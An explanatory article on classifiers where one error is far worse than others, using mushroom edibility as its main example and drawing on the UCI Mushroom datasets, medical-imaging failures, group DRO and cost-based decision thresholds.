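# Safety-Constrained Classification: The Poisonous Mushroom Problem and Other High-Stakes Decisions

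## What is the mushroom edibility problem?

Safety-constrained classification means sorting cases into categories while limiting one kind of mistake that does far more harm than the others. The mushroom edibility problem is a small example. A person finds a wild mushroom, notes its colour, its smell and where it grew, and must either eat it or throw it away. Computer scientists have used the task since 1987 as an exercise in machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples. Foragers now also use phone apps to judge edibility, though Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), consider the apps no substitute for expert identification.

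Eating a poisonous mushroom may destroy a forager's liver or kill them, whereas throwing away an edible one wastes only part of a meal.

### What the worse mistake costs

Amatoxins, which occur in the death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) and several other species, cause more than 90% of deaths from mushroom poisoning worldwide, according to *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The gut readily absorbs amatoxins, and liver cells take them up. Inside the cells, they bind to RNA polymerase, an enzyme needed to make proteins. Protein production falters, liver cells die, and the liver may fail. Cooking does not destroy amatoxins. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any treatment, and 10% to 20% of patients die even with medical care.

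The illness runs a misleading course, which Dimitrova and colleagues divide into four stages. The patient has no symptoms for eight to ten hours on average, and occasionally for more than a day. Vomiting, diarrhoea and abdominal pain follow for up to two days. The symptoms then ease and the patient seems to recover, but the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. In the last stage, several organs fail. A 29-year-old man in the CDC report ate 20 mushrooms from a local forest and went to an emergency department, which diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later.

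A forager also can't rely on a bad taste as a warning. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* page, the death cap and its relative the western destroying angel (*Amanita ocreata*) can look and taste like safe mushrooms, and even experienced foragers sometimes confuse the poisonous and safe kinds. The decision has to be right before the meal because the poison has been acting for hours by the time symptoms appear.

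California's poison control system typically receives reports of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year. Between 18 November 2025 and 17 March 2026 it received 39, after heavy rain produced large numbers of death caps and related mushrooms. Of the 39 patients, 32 recovered, three needed liver transplants and four died. The health department's later count, through 19 May 2026, was 50 cases, with at least four transplants and still four deaths. These cases are called suspected because laboratory tests for the toxin are not widely available, and the investigators instead defined a case by a hospital stay and signs of liver injury. Brandecker and colleagues think milder cases probably went unreported, so the death rate among everyone who ate such a mushroom may well be lower than the 10% in their series.

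Many of the patients mistook the mushrooms for similar-looking ones they had picked in other countries. A 49-year-old man ate mushrooms that resembled ones he had eaten safely in Mexico, and died after a week in hospital. The review *Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* attributes most mushroom poisonings to the same cause, amateur foragers mistaking a toxic species for an edible one. One wrong identification can poison several people. In California, a family of four, with children aged six and eight, fell ill after eating western destroying angels they had picked in a regional park.

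### Classifiers, and the ways they can be wrong

A *classifier* is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a category. The items in the description are the *features* (cap colour, odour, habitat), and the correct category is the *label*, here "edible" or "poisonous". The forager with memories of Mexico was using a classifier of a sort. In machine learning, a program builds the rule from *training data*, which are descriptions with their labels. The developer then tries the rule on *test data*, which are labelled examples not used in training. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases for which the rule returns the correct label.

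Many classifiers compute the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, then label it "poisonous" if that probability meets a threshold and "edible" if it doesn't. With a common default threshold of 0.5, a classifier would label a mushroom "edible" even if it had a 49% chance of being poisonous.

With two possible truths and two possible answers, there are four outcomes. Suppose that foragers show an app 1,000 mushrooms, of which 900 are edible and 100 poisonous, and that the results come out as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

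| | App answers "edible" | App answers "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| **Mushroom is edible** | 882: correct, a safe meal | 18: a good mushroom thrown away |
| **Mushroom is poisonous** | 2: false-edible errors | 98: correct, a poisoning avoided |

The app is right 980 times out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 98%. Accuracy counts the 18 wasted mushrooms and the two dangerous ones as 20 errors of equal weight.

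A *false-edible error* occurs when the classifier labels a poisonous mushroom edible. The more common terms, "false positive" and "false negative", are confusing here because their meaning depends on which class a writer treats as positive. A false-edible error is a false negative if the positive class is "poisonous", but a false positive if it is "edible".

Two rates describe how often such errors happen. The *miss rate* is the share of poisonous mushrooms that the classifier labels edible. In the example, it is 2 out of 100, or 2%. The *risk among cleared mushrooms* is the share of mushrooms labeled edible that are poisonous, which is what a person about to eat one wants to know. The app cleared 884 mushrooms and two of them were poisonous, so this risk is about 0.23%.

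The second number, though, depends on how common poisonous mushrooms are where the app is used. If half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous and the app's error rate on each kind is unchanged, it clears 10 of 500 poisonous mushrooms and 490 of 500 edible ones. Its accuracy is still 98% and its miss rate still 2%, but 10 of the 500 mushrooms it clears are poisonous, so the risk has risen from 0.23% to 2%.

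The California figures cover false-edible errors that ended in hospital and came to the poison control system's attention, which isn't enough to calculate either rate. The miss rate also depends on how many death caps foragers recognised and left alone, and the risk per cleared mushroom depends on how many wild mushrooms people ate without harm. Nobody has those counts, which is one reason researchers work with constructed data sets.

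### The 1987 data set

The best-known of these is the Mushroom data set, which Jeff Schlimmer donated to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in April 1987 while finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It has 8,124 records, of which 4,208 (51.8%) are edible and 3,916 (48.2%) poisonous, according to its documentation file, *Mushroom Database* (1987). Each record gives 22 features, all of them categories rather than measurements. They include the shape, surface and colour of the cap, whether the flesh bruises, odour, the spacing and colour of the gills, several properties of the stalk and its ring, the colour of the spore print (the deposit that a cap leaves on paper overnight), and habitat. One feature, the form of the stalk's root, is missing in 2,480 records.

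The dataset's documentation describes its records as "hypothetical samples" corresponding to 23 species in the Agaricus and Lepiota family, based on 26 pages of *The Audubon Society Field Guide to North American Mushrooms* (1981). A field guide describes the range of forms a species can take, such as a cap that may be brown or white. A hypothetical sample is one combination drawn from such ranges, not a mushroom that someone picked. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021) point out in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* that neither the method nor any intermediate data were ever published, so exactly how the 8,124 combinations were produced is unknown. Delve's *Mushrooms dataset* (1996), a copy of the data in a University of Toronto archive, lists their origin as "artificial".

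This limits what a test on the data can measure. The 8,124 records cover only 23 species, so each species appears about 353 times on average, with slightly different features. A classifier that does well has learned to tell apart the descriptions of 23 species in one book. The records also contain none of the mistakes foragers make, such as misjudging a smell or not realizing that a ring has fallen off. The 48.2% share of poisonous records depends on which species the guide covers on those pages and how many combinations of features each one received, not on how common poisonous mushrooms are in any wood. So however well a classifier does on this data set, nobody can use the data to estimate the risk that a mushroom it classifies as edible is poisonous.

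The "poisonous" label also covers species that may be harmless. The field guide grades species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended, and the data set merges the last two grades into "poisonous". This is sensible for a forager, since the advice is the same for both, but it makes the miss rate harder to interpret. A false-edible error counts the same whether the species is deadly or has never hurt anybody.

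A program trained on the 1987 records has probably never been given an example of the death cap, the mushroom that kills the most people. The records cover only the family of *Agaricus* and *Lepiota*. The death cap belongs to the genus *Amanita*, which is in a separate family in the field guide that Wagner and colleagues used for their own data.

The documentation repeats the field guide's warning that no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible. However, a few short rules, based mainly on odour, are enough to classify the 23 species in the data set. Wagner and colleagues therefore object to its popularity in teaching. They argue that it makes a hard and dangerous task look simple, and that it is neither representative nor a good example for students.

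### The larger Secondary Mushroom data set

Their replacement keeps the format of the 1987 data and widens its scope. Wagner and colleagues started from *Mushrooms and Toadstools*, an identification guide to 236 species, many of them common in Europe. They excluded 63 species that had no cap or might have missing attributes, leaving 173 species from 23 families. A program extracted the features from the text of each entry, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. The resulting table, which they call the primary data, has one row per species. Rows can contain ranges and alternatives. For example, the fly agaric, the familiar red mushroom with white spots, has a cap 10 to 20 cm across, and its cap surface is listed as "grooved, shiny".

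They simulated 353 individual mushrooms from each row, to match the 1987 average, which produced 61,069 records, 55% of them poisonous. Each record has 20 features, of which 17 are categories and three are measurements: cap diameter, stem height and stem width. Odour is missing because the guide's text had too little information about it. The "poisonous" class includes species of unknown edibility, as in the older data, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* (2023) page confirms. The paper also adds inedible species to the class.

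The simulation chose the value of each categorical feature at random, independently of the others. The fly agaric's cap, which the book describes as both shiny and grooved, was therefore shiny in some records and grooved in others, but never both. Wagner and colleagues note that in many species a young cap is convex and smooth, then flattens and dries with age, but the simulation paired shapes and surfaces without regard to age. They did correlate the three measurements, so that mushrooms with large caps tend to have long, thick stems, but they assumed the strength of the correlation and used the same values for all 173 species. They call the data a pilot and recommend having mycologists check it and replacing the assumptions with field observations.

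On these records, a random forest, a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees, reached 100% accuracy in the researchers' tests. They split the records at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. With 353 records per species, about 280 would on average go into training and about 70 into the test, so practically every mushroom in the test had hundreds of records of the same species in the training data. The perfect score shows that the forest can recognise new simulated specimens of species it already has. It doesn't show how well the forest would classify a species that the book leaves out, or a real specimen that doesn't match its entry. Wagner and colleagues conclude that, since many species resemble one another so closely, a plain edible-or-poisonous classification "cannot be reliable".

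### What a safety constraint adds

Maximizing accuracy, the usual aim in training a classifier, is the wrong aim for mushrooms, or at least an incomplete one. In the earlier example of 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of them poisonous, two classifiers that each make 20 errors both have an accuracy of 98%. But if the first makes all its errors on edible mushrooms and the second makes all of its on poisonous ones, their miss rates are zero and 20%, respectively.

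One remedy is to give the worse error more weight, as Wagner and colleagues do when they report the F2 score alongside accuracy. The F2 score combines recall (the share of poisonous mushrooms that the classifier catches) with precision (the share of its "poisonous" answers that are correct), and treats recall as twice as important. But under a weighted score, a classifier can still make up for some extra false-edible errors by rejecting fewer edible mushrooms, and the score may even rise.

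A *safety constraint* is a condition on false-edible errors that a classifier must meet before its other merits are compared, so those merits can't make up for failing it. Among the classifiers that meet the condition, the developer then chooses the most useful one, for example the one that correctly identifies the largest number of edible mushrooms. This second step matters because a program that labels every mushroom "poisonous" meets any such condition but is useless to a forager.

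The condition can take two forms. A *statistical constraint* limits an error rate on average over a population of cases, with a stated degree of confidence, such as "the miss rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence". The confidence figure is needed because the developer estimates the rate from a limited sample of labelled mushrooms, and an unlucky sample can make a bad classifier look good. This kind of constraint still allows some errors. If users show the app 100,000 poisonous mushrooms, a miss rate of 0.1% means 100 false-edible answers, and the constraint can't be used to predict who will receive them.

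A *hard constraint* is a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in a stated set, not just on average. For example, a designer could require that the classifier never answer "edible" for any combination of features that a field guide gives for the death cap. This constraint is weak because it applies only to descriptions of mushrooms. If a forager overlooks the ring on a death cap's stem or enters the wrong colour, the description may fall outside the set, and the constraint will not apply.

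Neither form implies the other. A classifier can obey the rule about death caps and still clear many other poisonous species. If death caps make up one in a thousand of the poisonous mushrooms that people show to an app, the app can miss every death cap and still keep its miss rate at 0.1%.

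## How can a classifier that is 99.9% accurate still recommend a lethal mushroom?

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation for the 1987 Mushroom data set contains a classifier that is 99.9% accurate. The documentation lists four short rules contributed in February 1997 by Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist in Toruń, Poland. He and his colleagues had used neural networks to extract them from the records. Duch had seen about ten papers within a year that derived fairly complicated rules from the same records, and he thought his own were probably the simplest possible.

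### Four rules and their errors

Each rule describes some of the poisonous mushrooms, and a mushroom that fits none of them counts as edible.

1. It has an odour other than almond or anise.
2. Its spore print is green.
3. It has no odour, its stalk is scaly below the ring, and the stalk above the ring is any colour but brown.
4. It has a white cap and grows among leaves.

The classifier improves with each added rule:

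| Rules in use | Poisonous records called edible | Accuracy | Miss rate | Risk among cleared mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 98.52% | 3.06% | 2.77% (1 in 36) |
| 1 and 2 | 48 | 99.41% | 1.23% | 1.13% (1 in 89) |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 99.90% | 0.20% | 0.19% (1 in 527) |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The file gives the errors and accuracies, and the last two columns follow from the 4,208 edible and 3,916 poisonous records. An accuracy of 98.52% on 8,124 records means 120 errors, which equals the number of poisonous records missed. The totals also match in the later rows, so all the rules' errors are false-edible errors. With three rules, the classifier clears all 4,208 edible records and eight poisonous ones, so 8 of the 4,216 records it clears, or 1 in 527, are poisonous.

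Accuracy is a poor measure of progress in this table. From the first row to the third, accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points, while the risk among cleared mushrooms falls by a factor of nearly 15.

The eight remaining errors are also alike. The documentation gives an alternative fourth rule, a white cap and growth in clusters, which also reaches 100%. Since either version catches all eight, they must all have white caps and grow in clusters among leaves. If a forager finds a mushroom like this that doesn't fit the first three rules, the classifier will label it "edible" every time. The 0.20% miss rate is therefore an average over kinds that the classifier always catches and one kind that it never does. If that kind made up a fifth of the poisonous mushrooms in a wood, the same three rules would miss a fifth of them.

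The "poisonous" label includes species of unknown edibility, so the records don't show whether any of those eight mushrooms were deadly. The accuracy would be 99.90% even if all eight were.

### Why the last errors fall on rare combinations

The eight records are an example of a *rare feature combination*, a set of feature values that occurs in few or no training examples. Errors tend to be concentrated in such combinations, partly because of the training objective.

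Most of these programs search for the classifier with the lowest *average loss*. Loss measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so eight records out of 8,124 can add at most 0.001 to the average. Suppose the only rule that caught those eight poisonous mushrooms also rejected nine edible ones. Adding the rule would remove eight errors and create nine, so the program would leave it out, even though most foragers would accept losing nine edible mushrooms to avoid eight poisonous ones.

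Developers also use *regularisation*, which penalises a classifier for being complicated. Suppose a classifier's score is its number of errors plus ten for each rule. One of Duch's rules scores 120 + 10 = 130, two score 48 + 20 = 68, three score 8 + 30 = 38, and four score 0 + 40 = 40. The lowest score is best, so the program stops at three rules and keeps the eight false-edible errors.

Pruning has much the same effect on a decision tree, which classifies a case by a series of splits on its features. Pruning removes branches that rest on few training examples. If the minimum is ten examples per branch, the tree can't have a branch for the eight white-capped mushrooms alone.

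Both practices make sense because the 1987 records use 22 features with more than 100 possible values between them, so some short rule will fit almost any handful of records by coincidence. Eight examples are too few to establish whether such a rule describes a poisonous species or an accident of the sample.

Mistakes in the data make this harder. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* traces the high error rates of rare cases to wrong feature values, missing values, wrong labels and the size of the training set. For example, suppose 800 edible mushrooms grow among leaves, and observers wrongly record 2% of their caps as white. That puts 16 edible records alongside the eight poisonous ones. Two-thirds of the records with a white cap and leaves now describe edible mushrooms, so a program that follows the majority will learn to classify all such mushrooms as edible. The same 16 mistakes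 would hardly affect a rule based on thousands of records.

Some combinations never appear in the training data. Suppose one mushroom in 10,000 has a particular combination, and a developer collects 8,124 mushrooms at random. Each has a 0.9999 chance of lacking the combination, so the chance that all of them lack it is 0.9999 to the power of 8,124, or about 44%. If the developer keeps 30% of the records for testing and trains on the other 5,686, the chance that the training data lack it rises to about 57%. For a 95% chance of collecting even one example, the developer would need roughly 30,000 mushrooms.

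Missing combinations that each make up only one mushroom in 10,000 can add up, because a wood can contain many of them. If 100 poisonous kinds each made up one mushroom in 10,000, a random collection of 8,124 would miss about 44 of them. Together those 44 would account for about one new mushroom in 225. The value lists in the UCI documentation allow some 1.4 quadrillion descriptions. Most surely never occur in nature, but 8,124 records could cover only a tiny part of those that do.

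A classifier that cannot abstain still gives an answer for a combination of features it has never seen. Duch's rules classify such a mushroom as "edible" unless it fits one of the four descriptions of poisonous ones.

### Small disjuncts

Researchers who study learned rules call this the problem of small disjuncts. A *disjunct* is one alternative in a definition of the form "poisonous if A, or B, or C". It is small if it covers only a few training examples. Duch's first rule covers 3,796 of the poisonous records, while his fourth covers only eight that the other rules don't.

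Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) described this problem in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, using two data sets. Later studies found it in many more, according to the research summary *Small Disjuncts*, which gives an example from Weiss and Hirsh (2000). They trained C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on the UCI Vote data to infer the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They then ranked the learned disjuncts by size. The smallest disjuncts together covered 20% of the correctly classified test cases but contained more than 90% of the errors. The small disjuncts therefore produced more than 36 times as many errors per correct answer as the large ones. The effect may be stronger in this example than in most, since the summary uses it as an illustration.

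Deleting the small disjuncts wouldn't solve the problem for mushrooms. Without Duch's fourth rule, the eight records get the default label, "edible". A tree that defaults to "poisonous" would instead reject rare edible kinds, which is a much less harmful mistake.

### Hidden groups in medical images

The same pattern occurs in neural networks that read X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines labels that cover several visibly different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours. The paper uses the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised groups inside a label. A single figure for the whole label can't reveal a failure on one of the groups.

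Their first case was a network that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance, which showed that the network had caught only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. The subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures but roughly a third of the misses.

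A second case involved pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took an existing network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers measured the network's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

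A patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on the patients who least needed the diagnosis. The network had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. It made most of its errors on the dangerous cases, and the worry is that a mushroom classifier could do the same.

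But rarity alone doesn't explain such failures. A network trained to tell normal bone and joint X-rays from abnormal ones had an overall AUC of 0.91. Images with metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal ones, but the network did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these images as abnormal. A classifier can likewise do poorly on a common poisonous mushroom if the mushroom closely resembles an edible one or its training labels are unreliable.

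### Training for the worst-off group

If a developer knows the groups, there is a direct remedy. Instead of minimising the average loss over all examples, the program can minimise the loss of whichever group does worst. Its name is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Suppose that the training data contain *m* groups, that group *g* has *n_g* of the *n* examples, and that its average loss is *L_g*. The two aims are then:

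- Standard training minimises (*n_1*/*n*) × *L_1* + … + (*n_m*/*n*) × *L_m*.
- Group DRO minimises the largest of *L_1*, …, *L_m*.

The first formula gives a small group a small weight, while the second doesn't depend on group size. The largest group loss is also the highest average loss possible for any mix of the groups, so if it is low, the average loss stays low even in a wood where a rare kind is suddenly common. This guarantee doesn't cover a kind that belongs to none of the groups.

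In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. They placed waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, mostly matching the bird to its background, and trained a network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. With standard training, the network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

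Group DRO at first ran into a difficulty because a large network can fit every training picture perfectly, including the 56 unusual ones. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest loss amounts to minimising the average. In a second experiment, on the hair colour of celebrities, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group because the networks had learned the rare training pictures without learning to recognise new ones like them.

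Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large internal values or by ending the training early. These were the test accuracies on the bird pictures:

| Setting | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
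| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the standard-training columns, the strong regularisation penalty lowered average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and worst-group accuracy by almost 39. A network that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and errors in the smallest groups add the least to an average loss, as with the penalty that removed Duch's fourth rule. Group DRO gave up very little average accuracy to raise accuracy in the worst group.

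These gains are large but fall well short of what a mushroom classifier needs. Even the best worst-group accuracy, 86.0%, means an error in about one of every seven pictures from that group. On a language task, early stopping helped, but a stronger regularisation penalty gave similar or worse results.

Small groups also remain harder to learn from. With the strong penalty and group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group of birds, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues propose adding a margin to each group's loss in proportion to 1/√*n_g*, where *n_g* is the number of records in the group. The margin for a group of eight records would be about 22 times as large as for a group of 3,796. Training would then give the small group more weight, but the adjustment can't supply the examples it lacks.

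### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. Species would be natural groups for mushrooms, but the 1987 records don't include them. A developer who wanted to prevent errors on the white-capped kind would first have to identify that group in the data.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label the test data accordingly, which revealed the weakness on subtle hip fractures, but this fails if they leave a group out. An expert can instead look for a pattern in the classifier's errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, but might overlook a dangerous group that appears only a few times.

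The third way is to let a program sort the cases into clusters with similar internal features and compare their error rates. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in the low-error cluster had a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person inspecting the clusters would soon have noticed the difference. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other, even though the network did much better on images with hardware.

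Clustering can also miss a weak group. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training teaches a deep network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference causes errors, the network's features may contain little trace of it, and clusters built from those features won't reveal it. The paper also criticises the usual practice of comparing results by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or sex, since many causes of failure aren't recorded.

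Even when the attributes are recorded, a developer can blame the wrong one for a classifier's errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, accounted for the relationships among attributes such as breast density, race and age. It found that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms. The white-capped mushrooms pose the same problem. All eight also grow in clusters and among leaves, so a developer can't tell from the errors alone which of the three traits matters.

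*Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats hidden stratification as the explanation for medical systems that do well on average but fail on particular groups, and group DRO as the standard objective for the worst group. Newer methods need fewer group labels. Some give extra weight to harder examples, and others retrain only the last layer of the network. But *Beyond Metadata* argues that these methods generally rely on some knowledge of the groups. Its own method, CAPRA, is meant to find weak groups when the information defining them is incomplete or missing. Finding these groups has thus become a separate research problem from training on them.

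All these methods need some examples of the weak group. Neither clustering nor an expert's review of errors can find a species that is absent from both the training and test data.

### Hasn't the mushroom task been solved?

Several kinds of model now classify the 1987 records perfectly. Schlimmer's own program levelled off at 95% accuracy in 1987, and Duch's rules reached 100% ten years later. *Automated mushroom classification* (Lata, Koli and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 algorithms on the data and singled out eight as accurate, with a random forest as the best. The data are also still used to compare algorithms in general, for example as one of nine two-class data sets in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026).

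A score of 100% shows that the recorded features are enough to separate the two classes in this file, which four rules had already shown in 1997. It is much weaker evidence about mushrooms in a wood. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 mushrooms would be missing from about 78% of random test sets of 2,438 records, the size that two recent mushroom papers used. The classifier could then score 100% whether or not it handles that combination correctly.

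A classifier can also score almost perfectly by relying on a pattern found only in its dataset. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an extreme case in a set of eye photographs. All the images of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, while those in the other six classes came from sources with images 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly separated the disease from the other classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images. A network could do equally well on such data without learning anything about eyes.

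Odour in the mushroom records is a real property of the mushrooms, not an artefact of storage, but its link to poison is suspiciously strong. Of the 3,916 poisonous records, 3,796 have an odour that no edible record has. The records cover only 23 species from one field guide, and the later simulation of 173 species can't show whether the pattern holds more widely because it leaves out odour.

*Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a classifier that made no errors on its internal test set of brain scans. The researchers had removed identical files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring scans of the same patient could have ended up in both the training and test data. The paper rightly warns that this may make the result look better than it is. A random split of the mushroom records creates a similar problem, because it puts the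 same species in both sets.

Another kind of 100% appears in a mushroom paper from 2026. Kandru, Akunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Mushroom Edibility Using Morphological Traits*, compared six models on the 1987 data, and one of them, an elastic net combined with a nearest-centroid classifier, achieved a precision of 100%. This means that every mushroom it called poisonous really was poisonous. But it also called 171 of the 1,181 poisonous test records edible, a miss rate of 14.5%. About one in eight of the mushrooms it cleared was poisonous. (The paper's text swaps the two classes in places, but the recall figures for each class settle which is which.)

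The elastic-net model had an accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 91.1% for another model, but it missed more poisonous records. The less accurate model missed only 28, and its other 189 errors were edible records it rejected. The elastic net rejected no edible records, so all of its errors were poisonous ones it accepted. A developer choosing by accuracy would prefer the elastic net, even though the other model had the lower miss rate.

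Kandru and colleagues' best model reached 98.03% accuracy, misclassifying 24 poisonous records as edible and 24 edible records as poisonous. That is slightly less accurate than Duch's first rule, which uses only odour and reaches 98.52%. But the model's miss rate is lower, at 2.0% instead of 3.1%, because only half of its errors are false-edible. The comparison is rough, since Duch measured his rules on all the records and Kandru and colleagues measured their model only on a test set.

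KabuTeach, a web application for foragers, is perhaps the clearest warning. Perdido and Palaoag (2026) present it in *A decision support system for mushroom classification using Naïve Bayesian algorithm*, and it was trained on the 1987 records. The user selects the mushroom's features from menus. If no stored record matches, the program estimates the probability of each class, treating the features as independent, and returns the more probable class. Its test accuracy was 88.15%. It called 260 of 1,164 poisonous records edible (22.3%), and 17% of the mushrooms it called edible were poisonous.

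Perdido and Palaoag acknowledge that this is a significant number given the danger and recommend improving it, but they still describe KabuTeach as a reliable tool for foragers. One reason they give is that its recall of 97.7% keeps the risk from poisonous mushrooms low, but that figure is the share of edible mushrooms that the program recognised and doesn't measure how many poisonous ones it let through.

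The KabuTeach paper gives an AUC of 0.98 in its results but 0.90 in its conclusion. If the higher figure is right, KabuTeach almost always assigns a higher probability of being poisonous to a poisonous mushroom than to an edible one. Many of the 260 errors would then be due to the default threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold would have caught some of them, but it would also have rejected more edible mushrooms.

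## When should a classifier say "edible", and when should it refuse to answer?

KabuTeach used the common default threshold of 0.5. Scikit-learn's programming guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a task such as judging credit, where the two kinds of error have different costs. A better threshold can be calculated from those costs.

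### The break-even probability

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule, which is to give the answer with the lowest expected cost. An answer's expected cost is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability for the case at hand.

Let *p* be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, *B* the value of a safe meal and *C* the cost of a poisoning, in the same units. Eating the mushroom brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *C* with probability *p*. Throwing it away brings nothing and costs nothing. Eating is therefore the better choice when

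(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. The default of 0.5 makes sense only if a poisoning is exactly as bad as losing one meal. If a poisoning is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01.

A developer can apply this threshold to the probabilities of a finished classifier or build the harm of each error into its training. For the second approach, Elkan proves how much to change the mix of training examples so that an ordinary program with a threshold of 0.5 gives the answers with the least expected harm. If a poisoning is 100 times as bad as a lost meal, the developer would keep every poisonous example and only one in 100 of the edible ones, which would leave 42 of the 4,208 edible records in the 1987 data. Elkan prefers to train on the original data and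 account for the harms afterwards, because changing the mix has little effect on several standard methods.

The threshold stays the same from wood to wood, but *p* depends on how common poisonous mushrooms are. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a mushroom a 0.5% chance of being poisonous in a wood where 10% of mushrooms are poisonous. In a wood where half are poisonous, the odds are nine times as high, so a mushroom with the same description has a 4.3% chance of being poisonous. A forager with a threshold of 1% should eat the mushroom in the first wood and throw it away in the second.

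### A competition that prices the errors

FungiCLEF, an annual competition in recognising fungi from photographs, has tested this approach. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score that gives a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible, 1 for calling an edible species poisonous, and 0 otherwise. The photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a public recording project, and experts checked the species labels. "Edible" here only means that a species isn't marked as poisonous.

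With these losses, the expected loss is 100 × *p* for answering "edible" and 1 − *p* for answering "poisonous". The two are equal at *p* = 1/101, or about 1%.

Entrants have to name a species, and their score depends on whether that species is poisonous. Suppose a model gives an edible species a probability of 95% and a poisonous one 5%. Naming the edible species has an expected penalty of 5, while naming the poisonous one has an expected penalty of only 0.95, so the model scores better by naming the poisonous species even though that answer is probably wrong. A real app should show the probable species separately from its advice about eating.

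The winning team in 2023, meng18, added a term to its training loss that penalised failures to recognise poisonous species. These were the results for the four teams in the final evaluation:

| Team | Average cost per observation | Poisonous observations called edible | Edible observations called poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 0.153 | 5.31% | 2.05% |
| stefanwolf | 0.194 | 6.73% | 2.56% |
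| word2vector | 0.268 | 9.73% | 2.48% |
| SSSAMMMM | 0.412 | 15.49% | 2.36% |

The overview contradicts itself about the last two columns. One passage gives the rates as they appear here, but another describes the rates of 2% to 2.5% as the share of poisonous species called edible. The cost scores show that the first passage is correct. The organisers scored all four teams on the same 45,021 observations, so every team's figures must imply the same share of poisonous observations. They do so only if the larger rates are the miss rates, which makes that share 2.5% for every team.

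By this calculation, the winner called 60 of about 1,130 poisonous observations edible. Those 60 errors made up 87% of its total penalty, although it also rejected some 900 edible observations. About one in 700 of the observations it called edible was poisonous.

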